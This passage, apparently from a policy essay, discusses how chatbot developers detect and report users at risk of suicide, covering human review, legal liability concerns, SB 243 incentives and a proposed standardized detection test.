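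Improving detection also reduces privacy, because people have to read some conversations to check the software. OpenAI already does this for Trusted Contact, a feature that alerts a person chosen by an adult user if the user seems to be in serious danger. Trained staff review each case before an alert goes out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A count of confirmed cases would be more reliable than an automated estimate, but would cover only people who had signed up.

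Developers also have legal reasons to say little. A California court has combined several mental-health cases against OpenAI, and in June several states subpoenaed the company over users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A plaintiff could use an estimate of 1.2 million suicidal users a week to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. The FDA's medical-device rules address a similar fear by stating that a report isn't an admission that the device caused the harm. Lawmakers could give chatbot reports the same status and still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying records.

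Finally, requiring developers to publish data could discourage them from measuring it, just as requiring them to report incidents could discourage testing. There is no direct evidence that this has happened with chatbots, but under SB 243 an operator that detects fewer suicidal users will report fewer referrals. A regulator could counter this by having every developer run its detector on the same simulated conversations and publish the share of cases detected alongside its yearly referral count. The regulator could start with Transluce's 50,000 public transcripts.
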